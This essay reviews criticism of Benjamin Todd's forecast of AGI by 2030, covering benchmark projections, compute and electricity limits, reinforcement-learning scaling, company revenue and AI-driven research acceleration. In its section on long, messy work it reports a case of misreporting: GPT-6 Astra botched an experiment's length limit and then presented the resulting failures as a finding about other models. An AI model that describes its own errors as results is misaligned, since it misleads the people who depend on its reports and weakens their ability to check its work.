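# Reception and criticism of Benjamin Todd's writing on AGI timelines

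## What Todd argued and where people responded

Benjamin Todd is a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, and has written about artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2014. AGI has no agreed definition, but Todd uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. In March 2025, he argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* that it could plausibly arrive within about five years. Critics objected to the essay's reliance on test scores, its assumption that spending on AI could keep growing, and its treatment of expert opinion.

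By Todd's own account, the essay first appeared on 21 March 2025. It then appeared on Substack, where Todd's archive dates it 6 April, and on two discussion sites, the EA Forum (for the effective altruism movement) and LessWrong (whose members write mainly about AI and reasoning). The version now on the 80,000 Hours site, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, is a revision from October 2026.

Todd wrote the essay as the first chapter of a guide for newcomers. One EA Forum reader asked what use it was, since the argument seemed better suited to betting on markets than to changing the future. Todd answered that people who want to help need to understand the strategic picture, and that in his experience the belief that powerful AI might come soon does more than anything else to make people take its risks seriously. He acknowledged that the message could also lead some people to speed up AGI, but expected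 the guide to increase the safety workforce by a larger proportion.

### The argument

The essay is long, but its reasoning comes down to four premises.

1. Four things drove recent progress: pretraining on ever more computing power, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, more calculation at the moment of answering, and software that lets models act as agents.
2. All four can continue until about 2028, and perhaps until 2032.
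3. If they do, extending past rates of improvement on standard tests leads to systems that could speed up AI research itself.
4. Computing power and the research workforce cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. Either AI becomes good enough by about then to sustain its own progress, or progress slows.

In pretraining, developers feed a network enormous amounts of text, have it predict missing words, and adjust its billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Todd reported that training compute for leading models had grown more than fourfold a year since the start of the deep learning era, and that each tenfold increase had brought a steady gain across many tests. Researchers had also found more efficient methods, so the compute needed for a given level of performance fell tenfold every two years, or about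 threefold a year. Todd called the combination of these two trends effective compute, which grew about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it would grow roughly 250,000-fold in five years. Todd estimated that GPT-4 (2023) used about 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2 (2019), and expected that by around 2028 someone would have trained a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

In reinforcement learning on reasoning, developers give a pretrained model problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles, and have it write out a chain of steps. They then adjust the model to produce more chains like the ones that ended in the right answer. Todd wrote that this did not seem to work before 2023, because individual steps went wrong too often. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 reached about 70% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing on the same set of science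 questions, which people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could usefully reason for the equivalent of about a minute and o1 for about an hour, based on how much text a person could produce in that time. OpenAI had found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it used up to 100 times more test-time compute.

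Agent scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, and a loop of planning, acting and checking the result. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal in long jobs. If each step of a 20-step job succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds about one time in ten; at 99% per step, it succeeds about eight times in ten. Todd called agency the most uncertain of the four drivers, and agreed with a reader on the EA Forum who suggested that it was the limiting step.

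Todd turned these drivers into a forecast by projecting trends in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. The argument relied most on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, which is 50% for METR's headline figure. On METR's software and computer tasks, GPT-2 had a time horizon of a few seconds, GPT-4 a few minutes, and the best models of early 2025 just under an hour. Todd projected that the time horizon would reach several weeks by the end of 2028.

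That projection depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin said the doubling time was seven months until mid-2024 and four months since. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the projection reaches about two working weeks by the end of 2028 with a seven-month doubling time, and more than a working year with a four-month one.

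In his fourth premise, Todd argued that AGI is most likely to arrive when the inputs to AI progress are growing fastest, whereas people who don't know when it will come tend to assume it is about as likely in one five-year stretch as in the next. He expected money, electricity and chip production to slow the growth of compute somewhere between 2028 and 2032. Research progress would also become harder to sustain, because each discovery makes the next one harder and a constant pace needs an ever larger workforce. OpenAI had already grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. Todd argued that if AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived by 2032, the chance of it arriving in any given year drops substantially.

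Todd first wrote that if growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency slowed from threefold to 50% a year, a leap as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years, up from two and a half. This looks too pessimistic. If each grows by 50%, together they grow 2.25-fold a year, and the leap takes about seven years. It would take about 14 only if the two combined grew by 50%. The October 2026 revision gives a milder estimate, in which two years of progress would take five to seven. The original therefore overstated the contrast between AGI by 2030 and a long wait.

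### How strong the claim was

Todd planned around two scenarios. In one, AI capable of transformative effects arrives by around 2030 and progress continues or accelerates. In the other, AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks but never manages long, ill-defined ones, and the world looks more or less normal. He put them at roughly 50:50, though his figure could vary between 30% and 80% "depending on the day". His firmest claim was that a probability below 10% for AGI before 2030 seemed to him clearly overconfident. He also thought the heads of the AI companies were probably too optimistic. In the introduction to the audio version of *The Case for AGI by 2030*, he told listeners that AGI by that date was not guaranteed.

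These numbers refer to AI that contributes meaningfully to AI research, which is the event Todd preferred to forecast. His threshold was a research team with AI tools becoming more than twice as productive as one without them. That would amount to doubling the workforce and might be enough to start a feedback loop. He wrote that AI that does almost all remote work more cheaply than a person "may well take longer" because of a long tail of obstacles. If AGI only means reasoning better than almost anyone who has an hour to think, he considered it basically here already. Someone who doubts that AI will be doing most office jobs by 2030 could accept much of this and disagree only about whether faster AI research can come first.

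Todd also presented a case against his own conclusion in the essay. Even if AI becomes superhuman at discrete tasks with clear answers, it may remain poor at long, messy, context-dependent work, because such work offers no quick check of success for reinforcement learning and barely appears in the training data. Most skilled jobs consist largely of such work. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the other half still takes as long as before, so total output only about doubles. In this scenario, AI would remain a tool, its revenue would not justify much larger training runs, and progress would slow sharply after about 2028.

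Todd's main answer was METR's trend, which he took as a sign that models were getting better at handling context and complexity. He added that long tasks can probably be split into short ones. The first answer is weaker than it sounds because, as Wiblin pointed out, METR's tasks are fairly cleanly specified jobs in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, while the objection concerns other kinds of work. Todd called the future of this trend perhaps the central question in AI forecasting, and he recommended three opposing pieces: Steve Newman's *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Matthew Barnett's *The promise of reasoning models* and Thane Ruthenis's *A bear case*. In a June 2025 newsletter on the reasons to expect a longer path, his organisation, 80,000 Hours (2025), told subscribers there was a good chance that AGI would not arrive by 2030.

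### How Todd's view moved

Over the rest of 2025, many forecasters pushed their dates back, as AI agents proved too unreliable for most uses. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, FutureSearch's April 2026 comparison of named forecasters, shows Todd as the only one in the group whose date moved closer during 2025. The comparison is rough, since it uses a stricter definition than Todd's, under which AI does most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, and FutureSearch acknowledged stretching some forecasts to fit. Everyone in the group who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

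By 2026 Todd was talking mostly about the automation of AI research. On the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, he said he had visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February and was "pretty shocked" that several forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance of it happening within the year. He said that once an AI agent can do AI research, each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on existing chips, enlarging the research workforce about a thousandfold. Research would speed up by far less than that, because experiments would still have to share a limited supply of chips. Todd cited an estimate from the research group Forethought that five years of progress could plausibly fit into one. He also wrote an essay, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy very fast*, and by October he was summarizing the possible effect as three to five years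 of progress in under one.

In the same interview, Todd replaced his two scenarios with three. In the first, the people at the leading companies are right, and an automated AI researcher arrives within a couple of years and AGI around 2030 or even 2028. In the second, they are right about the process but too optimistic about obstacles, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, the current approach stops yielding progress, more compute becomes too expensive, and a plateau follows, possibly for decades. He gave no probabilities on the podcast, but the October revision assigned 40% to the fast scenario, 30% to a medium one before 2036, and 30% to everything else. These figures assume no major pause, and each could shift by 25 percentage points.

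That is a surprisingly small change from the 50:50 of March 2025, given that AI improved faster than Todd expected in the eighteen months between. The fast scenario now ends around 2029, a little earlier than the old cut-off, so giving it 40% is close to his original estimate. His forecast for the years after 2030 changed more. The original essay mentioned an arrival in the early 2030s only as a hybrid case, but Todd now gives it nearly a third of the probability and puts AGI by 2035 above 50%. His wording of the target is also more demanding, having changed from human level or better on "most" cognitive tasks to better than humans on "almost all" of them.

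### Where people responded

The only relevant exchange on LessWrong was a short one under Todd's own cross-post. A commenter disputed his training costs and then the idea of effective compute, arguing that many efficiency gains hold only for particular skills or data and fade as models grow. The commenter estimated that efficiency improves by perhaps 1.5-fold a year over the long run, where Todd had assumed threefold. At that lower rate, with training compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute would grow about 8,000-fold in five years instead of 250,000-fold. Todd replied that the forecast still had to include some algorithmic progress, but said the technical points were getting beyond his expertise and that he saw his role as synthesising what experts say.

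The fullest discussion was on the EA Forum, where the essay drew 33 comments, many of them Todd's replies. This is a narrow sample, since the forum's readers hear far more about AI risk than most people do, but it still contained plenty of disagreement. One reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, and Todd replied that his investments already exposed him heavily to them. Another, who works in materials science, found the essay well written but thought AGI by 2030 unlikely, and objected to its use of a study in which an AI tool had made top materials researchers 80% faster. Todd and this reader argued over what the result meant, but neither questioned the data. MIT later said it had no confidence in the data, and Todd removed the study from the revision.

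Other readers complained that the essay opened with company chiefs who profit from optimism, and that Todd gave too little weight to surveys with later dates. One argued that the companies' own revenue projections were too low to be consistent with AGI by 2027. Several commenters questioned whether a model that excels on a benchmark can do the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

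## Do benchmark scores show that AGI is near?

Todd's forecast depends on benchmark scores continuing to rise at about their past rate, and on the skills behind them carrying over to work that nobody has turned into a test. Readers can check the first condition against the numbers Todd gave for the end of 2026. Most of the critics on the EA Forum disputed the second.

### The projections to the end of 2026

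The essay listed ten benchmarks, giving for each the best AI result in 2022, the best at the end of 2024, and a rough extrapolation two years ahead. Models had already come close to the maximum score on three of them (two broad sets of knowledge and reasoning questions and one set of school competition maths problems), which left little to forecast. The other seven are listed below.

| Benchmark | 2022 | End of 2024 | Projected for end of 2026 |
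|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 25%, the same as guessing | about 90% | saturated |
| Humanity's Last Exam (3,000 very hard questions) | under 3% | 9% | 40% to saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software fixes, mostly under an hour) | under 10% | 70% | saturated |
| FrontierMath (problems for professional mathematicians) | 0% | 25% | 50% to saturated |
| RE-Bench (seven AI research engineering tasks) | none | beats experts given 2 hours | beats experts given 10–100 hours |
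| METR time horizon | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Situational awareness (questions about the model itself) | under 30% | 60% | perhaps 90% |

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Several of these ranges are wide, and a score could hardly be too high for a projection of "50% to saturated". FrontierMath still reached the top of its range. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI reports 98% on the hardest tier of problems in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its autumn 2026 model.

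The time-horizon row matters most to the argument. Going from 30 minutes to 6 hours in two years is a 12-fold rise, or one doubling every 6.7 months. That is close to the seven-month doubling time that held until mid-2024, and much slower than the four months since. With a four-month doubling time, half an hour would have grown 64-fold over the same two years, to 32 hours. The essay mentioned the faster recent trend, but the table was not based on it.

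Checking this row takes some care. The projection used METR's headline figure, at 50% success, while Todd's later review gives the horizon at 80%. AI fails more often on longer tasks, so the 80% horizon is always the shorter of the two. Todd reports that it passed three hours in April 2026. If every extra hour of work carries the same risk of failure, three hours at 80% corresponds to roughly nine hours at 50%, and AI had beaten the six-hour projection with at least eight months to spare. (Todd also made a formal forecast of six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. That was a much harder target, and in October he thought it was on track.)

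Todd judged that about three of the projections were on track and three or four were too slow. He gave two reasons for the slow ones. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd assessed the projections himself, and he says they were never formal forecasts. But the mistakes he admits to all underestimated progress, while his critics expected him to overestimate it.

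Some sceptics complain that people who predict AGI reinterpret their failed predictions. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by September and later said this was true "on many teams, not uniformly". The complaint is about the general view that AGI is near, and it fits Todd's table poorly because he published numbers and then scored them. Another EA Forum critic of short timelines names 80,000 Hours as one of the view's proponents but concentrates on a different article, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

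### Olympiad proofs

The commenters under the essay mostly doubted Todd's interpretation of the scores. One compared the 25% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model on FrontierMath with a result from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high school students. Within hours of the contest, before the solutions could have leaked into any training data, researchers gave the problems to six reasoning models and had experts grade the proofs. No model scored above 5%. The commenter acknowledged that this wasn't a direct comparison, because the researchers had tested o3-mini, not o3.

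Todd replied that he had only just come across the paper. He thought the two results were consistent, since o3-mini scored only about 10% on FrontierMath and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another of the six, scored about 3%. He added that the Olympiad graders had judged whole proofs, whereas FrontierMath requires only a correct final answer, and that he had heard that a newer model, Gemini 2.5, scored 20% on the same Olympiad problems.

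The point about proofs is a significant concession. A model can reach the right number through a flawed argument, and training that rewards right answers doesn't directly correct the flaws. So the 25% score was weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning than the essay made it seem, and the commenter was right to bring it up.

The weakness didn't last. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems the month before, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Open problems have no known answer to check against, so a solution has to be judged on its reasoning. Much as the sceptics did, Todd had thought there might be a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small.

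### ARC puzzles and the LeCun quotation

Another commenter preferred ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Ordinary people averaged 60%, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini scored 0.0%, and no model had reached 5%. The commenter thought that tests that reward memorising large amounts of text do not measure general intelligence.

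The same comment criticized how the essay treated Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In 2022 LeCun had said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so a model trained on text would never learn it. Todd quoted this and then showed GPT-4 getting it right within a year. The commenter called this a "gotcha" that avoided LeCun's real argument, which was that these models lack a dependable grasp of time, causes and everyday physics. The commenter reported that o3-mini had recently blamed an economic downturn on a natural disaster that happened a month after it. On this view, one correct answer is weak evidence of understanding, because understanding something means getting it right reliably.

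Todd did not reply to this comment. He came closest to answering it in the essay, where he wrote that the limitations of current systems are less interesting than where the systems are heading, and noted that LeCun himself now expected human-level AI within "several years".

LeCun's 2022 claim was specific and GPT-4 refuted it, so the quotation was fair, but it supports only a narrow point. A commenter who asks for reliability is asking for something like an 80% or 99% time horizon instead of the 50% one, and a single good answer from GPT-4 doesn't show how reliable a model is.

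AI models have since scored much higher on puzzles of this kind. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, puts a model in an unfamiliar environment that it has to explore. An October 2026 report by EconoTimes gives both results that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded for OpenAI's model, Astra: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with a provider-specific adapter. In OpenAI's announcement, the foundation's Greg Kamradt says that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The commenter cited a different test, so the scores can't be compared directly, but this family of puzzles is no longer a plausible example of something AI cannot do.

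The same model's scores differed by 37 points between the two setups, so a good part of a score can depend on the software around the model. This is consistent with Todd's account, which counts such scaffolding among four drivers of progress. It also makes it harder to treat a single score as a measure of intelligence.

### The materials science study

Todd also cited the materials study as evidence that AI was already useful outside tests. The commenter who works in the field pointed out that the study's AI tool was a specialised network, not a language model, and that it produced candidate structures in bulk for an experienced person to sift through. The commenter disliked the paper calling this "idea generation". The 80% speed-up applied only to researchers already in the top tenth, while the firm as a whole gained about 40% more patents and 20% more prototypes. Other steps then became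 the bottleneck. The commenter's own team already had more ideas than it had time to try, so a tool that produced more would not have helped much.

Todd answered that he had deliberately picked an example beyond language models, that the gains sounded meaningful to him, and that people underrate brute force. He expected AI to become useful to science well before it had the kind of insights people associate with genius.

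MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, so the 80%, 40% and 20% figures can no longer support either Todd's example or the commenter's argument that the effect was smaller. The commenter's point about bottlenecks is unaffected because it came from experience in a lab. It is also a version of the objection that Todd took most seriously.

### Long and messy work

If AI masters well-defined tasks but stays poor at long, ill-defined ones, benchmarks will keep saturating while most jobs stay out of reach. Todd expected otherwise, partly because of how errors compound over many steps. If each step of a 20-step job, such as booking a hotel, is 90% reliable, the job succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If each step is 99% reliable, it succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A modest gain in reliability therefore turns a useless agent into a useful one, and the change would look sudden to outside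 observers.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the job, but neither is quite true. If an agent gets every step right in nine jobs out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth, its reliability per step is still 90%, but it completes 90% of jobs. Agents may also recover from errors. One that gets 90% of steps right first time, then catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, is effectively 99% reliable per step and completes 82% of jobs. The 12% figure is therefore probably too low for agents that check their work. But the success rate still falls quickly as jobs get longer. At 99% per step, a job of 200 steps succeeds only about 13% of the time.

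Recovery also depends on noticing that something has gone wrong, which is difficult in messy work. This makes training harder too, since reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. Todd expected that reasoning skills learned on maths and code would "probably generalise at least a bit" to other fields, and called the extent of this generalisation a crucial question. People in the industry had hoped that reasoning would generalise broadly, because teaching models to follow instructions had generalised surprisingly well. But the 80,000 Hours podcast later recounted that, during 2025, it became apparent that reasoning was not generalising to messier domains in the same way.

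Todd's own evidence also gave reason for caution. On RE-Bench, agents built on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human experts when both had two hours. But the experts gained more from extra time, and when both had about four hours, they outperformed the agents.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and created FrontierMath, ran the most direct test of the objection. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that its staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

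The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples, as the objection predicts. For example, while running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The ability to recover from mistakes doesn't help in a case like this, because the agent never detected the mistake.

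Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a big gap in useful work between two models that score about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The index can also hide a model's relative weaknesses on particular kinds of test. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score and a record in maths, but trailed Fable 5.1 on software.

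The test uses a small set of tasks from one unusual employer, whose own staff set the standard. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That is sensible, but it means the test loses tasks that models can do as they improve. Hong and colleagues also caution that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put models 65% of the way to automation, since they may be meeting the easy ones first. The same caution applies to the 82% figure. Still, Epoch's staff measure AI for a living and would presumably be glad to hand over some of the work, and I see no better evidence among the sources that models can score highly without producing usable work.

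The gap between AI's scores and its value may not last. Hong and colleagues think the value lags because work that is two-thirds right still needs a person to find and fix the rest, and that AI will take over each task once it crosses the threshold of reliability. Todd makes the same point about reliability. It is compatible with AI taking over few tasks for a long time and then many in quick succession. Ethan Mollick, who writes a newsletter about using AI, comes to a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) after using the model. He calls it "almost" AGI, and defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts. If he is right, the commenter's complaint about ridiculous mistakes is now more out of date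 than the complaint about judgement.

The research tasks matter most for Todd's forecast because the event he cares about is AI speeding up AI research. On these tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. These would be serious faults in a researcher, but an assistant with them can still be very useful to a team, and Todd's threshold was a team that becomes twice as productive with AI. That depends on how much time the models' work saves after somebody has corrected it, whereas Epoch graded the work's quality.

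## Can the growth behind AI progress continue?

Todd expected AI to keep improving largely because companies would keep spending more on it. He argued that they could do so comfortably until about 2028 and only with great difficulty after that.

### The calculation up to 2028

Todd forecasts a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by around 2028. He gets this figure by compounding the growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency over about five years. Training compute grows about 1,000-fold (4⁵ = 1,024) and algorithmic efficiency about 300-fold (10^2.5 ≈ 316).

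Training compute grew fourfold a year because spending rose 2.5-fold, chips became 1.3 times faster, and chipmakers gained about another 1.3-fold by adapting the chips to AI work. On a logarithmic scale, nearly two-thirds of the growth came from companies spending more.

Todd estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, a run five years later costs about $4 billion. Todd's model gave $6 billion, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had projected about $10 billion, and Todd thought the real cost might be two or three times that. Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet each earned between $62 billion and $100 billion in 2024, so any of them could afford such a run. The hardware costs much more than the run because a company also uses the chips for other work before and after. Todd estimated that the necessary cluster would cost about $60 billion.

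Part of this growth has a limit. Todd estimated that the total compute available for AI was growing only threefold a year, and that training compute grew faster because companies gave training a larger share. Once that share stops rising, effective compute grows ninefold a year instead of twelvefold. Over five years, that is growth of about 60,000-fold instead of 250,000-fold.

### Limits after 2028

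Todd expected the next tenfold increase to be much harder. A cluster ten times larger would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more than these companies earn in a year and comparable to the Apollo programme. The step after that would cost trillions, and Todd thought it would happen only if AI became a top military priority or was already earning trillions.

Electricity is also a constraint. Todd calculated that if chip sales held steady, AI chips would use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a tenfold increase would require 40%. Other estimates for 2028 ranged from 3.5% to RAND's 8.4%, and ten times RAND's figure would be most of the country's supply.

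The supply of chips could also limit growth. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, but in early 2025 it still used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. Todd thought it could comfortably make five times as many AI chips by switching capacity from phones, but that making 50 times as many would be a huge challenge, since its total capacity had been growing by only about 10% a year. Spending on AI chips was doubling annually. If the number of chips also doubled annually, it would reach five times its early 2025 level in mid-2027 and 50 times in late 2030, so this constraint could begin to matter slightly before Todd's window of 2028 to 2032.

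### How sharp would the slowdown be?

The essay put the next big leap after a slowdown at more than 14 years instead of about seven, which made the years before 2030 look decisive. The table shows how much that wait depends on the growth rate. It treats the leap as a 243-fold increase, the result of 2.5 years of ninefold annual growth (9^2.5).

| Growth per year | Combined growth | Time for a 243-fold leap | Gain over ten years |
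|---|---|---|---|
| 3x compute, 3x algorithms | 9x | 2.5 years | about 3.5 billion-fold |
| 1.5x compute, 1.5x algorithms | 2.25x | 6.8 years | about 3,300-fold |
| 1.5x for both together | 1.5x | 13.5 years | about 58-fold |

Changing the starting rate doesn't make the essay's figure correct. With twelvefold growth, the leap is about 500-fold, and 50% growth in each input still covers it in under eight years.

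This weakens the conclusion that AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer. If AI in 2030 is one such leap short of AGI, then AGI arrives around 2044 on the essay's figure and around 2037 on the corrected one. Progress would still slow to a little over a third of its former speed, but the 2030s would bring about one and a half leaps, enough to make AGI in that decade a serious possibility even if AI never helps to improve itself. Todd later gave substantial probability to the early 2030s, which fits the corrected arithmetic better than his original two scenarios did.

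### Data and diminishing returns

The growth rates matter only if more compute keeps producing better models. Todd called training data the most plausible bottleneck, because pretraining needs vast amounts of text and the internet holds a limited supply of good writing. The best analysis Todd had found suggested there would be enough data for a 2028-scale training run. Todd also argued that a shortage was no longer crucial, because reasoning models can produce their own data. One model's correct solutions become training examples for the next, which can then solve harder problems.

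Companies had plenty of room to expand this method in early 2025. Todd estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had used only about $1 million of compute, and the biggest companies could spend $1 billion.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argued that the growth of pretraining had already stalled and that companies had turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead. Ord is doubtful about reinforcement learning because a model learns so little from it. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token (a word or part of one) it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write hundreds of pages and be graded only on whether its final answer was right. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance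 Initiative, Ord estimated that this cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Using OpenAI's published results, Ord then found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning when answering takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and other researchers had estimated that matching the gain from such an increase takes about 1,000 times more reasoning. A forum version of the paper, *How well does RL scale*, therefore puts the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning at about 1,000,000-fold.

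Ord's figures are a problem for the essay's forecast. Todd guessed that companies might scale up reinforcement learning 40,000-fold by the end of 2028, with a range of 400 to 400,000. On Ord's figures, a 40,000-fold increase would produce about three-quarters of a GPT generation of progress, and even a 400,000-fold increase would produce slightly less than one. The essay had projected two generations from pretraining alone over the same period.

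Longer reasoning has a different drawback, which is that the company pays for it every time someone asks a question. Wiblin explained in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute per question, but there weren't enough chips in the world to reach 10 or 100 minutes in ordinary use. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models appeared to come from thinking time. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human engineer.

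Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reached a milder conclusion about training. The compute used for reasoning training could not keep growing tenfold every few months, because it would soon match that of the largest training runs. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

The best reply to Ord is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which accepts that his framing is useful but points out that the price of any given capability falls quickly and that data on reinforcement learning are limited. If the price falls tenfold every two years, as the essay's trend implies, a model that needs 30 times more reasoning falls to its predecessor's original price in about three years. Ord's argument therefore bears more on who can afford the best performance at first than on whether it arrives.

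Wiblin's broader doubt about the pessimistic case he had just laid out was that, although returns to each method of improving AI fall as companies scale it up, they have so far always found another method. The essay relied on the same pattern when it projected at least one new driver of progress within four years. The hope that this pattern will continue rests on a short record, and nobody can say in advance what the next method will be. Still, progress sped up in the months after January 2026, when Wiblin reported that analysts had come to expect it to slow. Ord's ratios may well be right for the methods of 2025, but they turned out to be a poor guide to the pace of the whole field.

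### The revenue objection

Companies' ability to pay for ever larger training runs depends partly on what AI earns. One EA Forum commenter thought the companies' own revenue projections were evidence against AGI by 2027, because the commenter expected "something far scarier" from a company with AGI. Anthropic projected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027, and OpenAI projected $100–120 billion in 2029. Microsoft already took in $250 billion a year.

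Todd replied that revenue would lag behind capability. He expected AI to make money first in a few fields with low barriers, especially programming. If it then became useful for AI research, companies would devote much of their computing power to that, and AGI could arrive before most businesses had adopted AI. Revenue would explode only afterwards, and he thought OpenAI was very unlikely to tell investors that. Todd conceded that $100 billion in 2029 was harder to reconcile with early AGI, and suggested that OpenAI thought investors wouldn't believe a higher figure. Another commenter asked whether this meant OpenAI told the truth when it said AGI was near and lied when it said otherwise. Todd answered that he didn't especially trust its statements in either case.

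That exchange left Todd in a weak position. If low projections are compatible with early AGI because companies hide their real expectations, no projection can be evidence against the forecast. But the commenter's argument depended on the projections being roughly right, and they were much too low.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts the growth in the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and an annualised eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year, but its projection implied growth of only about 3.3-fold a year from roughly $1 billion in 2024. At tenfold growth, it would pass the projected $34.5 billion during 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year, but its projection implied slightly less than a doubling each year. At threefold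 growth from about $4 billion in 2024, it would pass the projected $100 billion in 2027, two years early.

This is more directly relevant to the limits on spending than to whether AGI is near, which it doesn't show, since a very useful programming tool could earn as much. The essay described a race between the cost of the next training run and the revenue to pay for it, and through early 2026 revenue was ahead. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total.

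### Can AI make up for a shortage of researchers?

The essay described a second race, in which AI has to start contributing to research before companies run out of people to hire. Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, doubts that automating research would be enough to set off the feedback loop Todd described. Erdil expects AGI much later than Todd does. Todd called him one of the best proponents of that view and linked to a podcast debate featuring him.

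Erdil argues, in part, that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company that multiplies its researchers without multiplying its chips gets a long queue of untested ideas. He also thinks that innovation depends on many people learning by doing across the economy, so a few companies with a large supply of reasoning would run short of the knowledge and equipment needed to use it. The essay listed a version of this argument among the ways progress could disappoint, but didn't answer it.

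METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to measuring the effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

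The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

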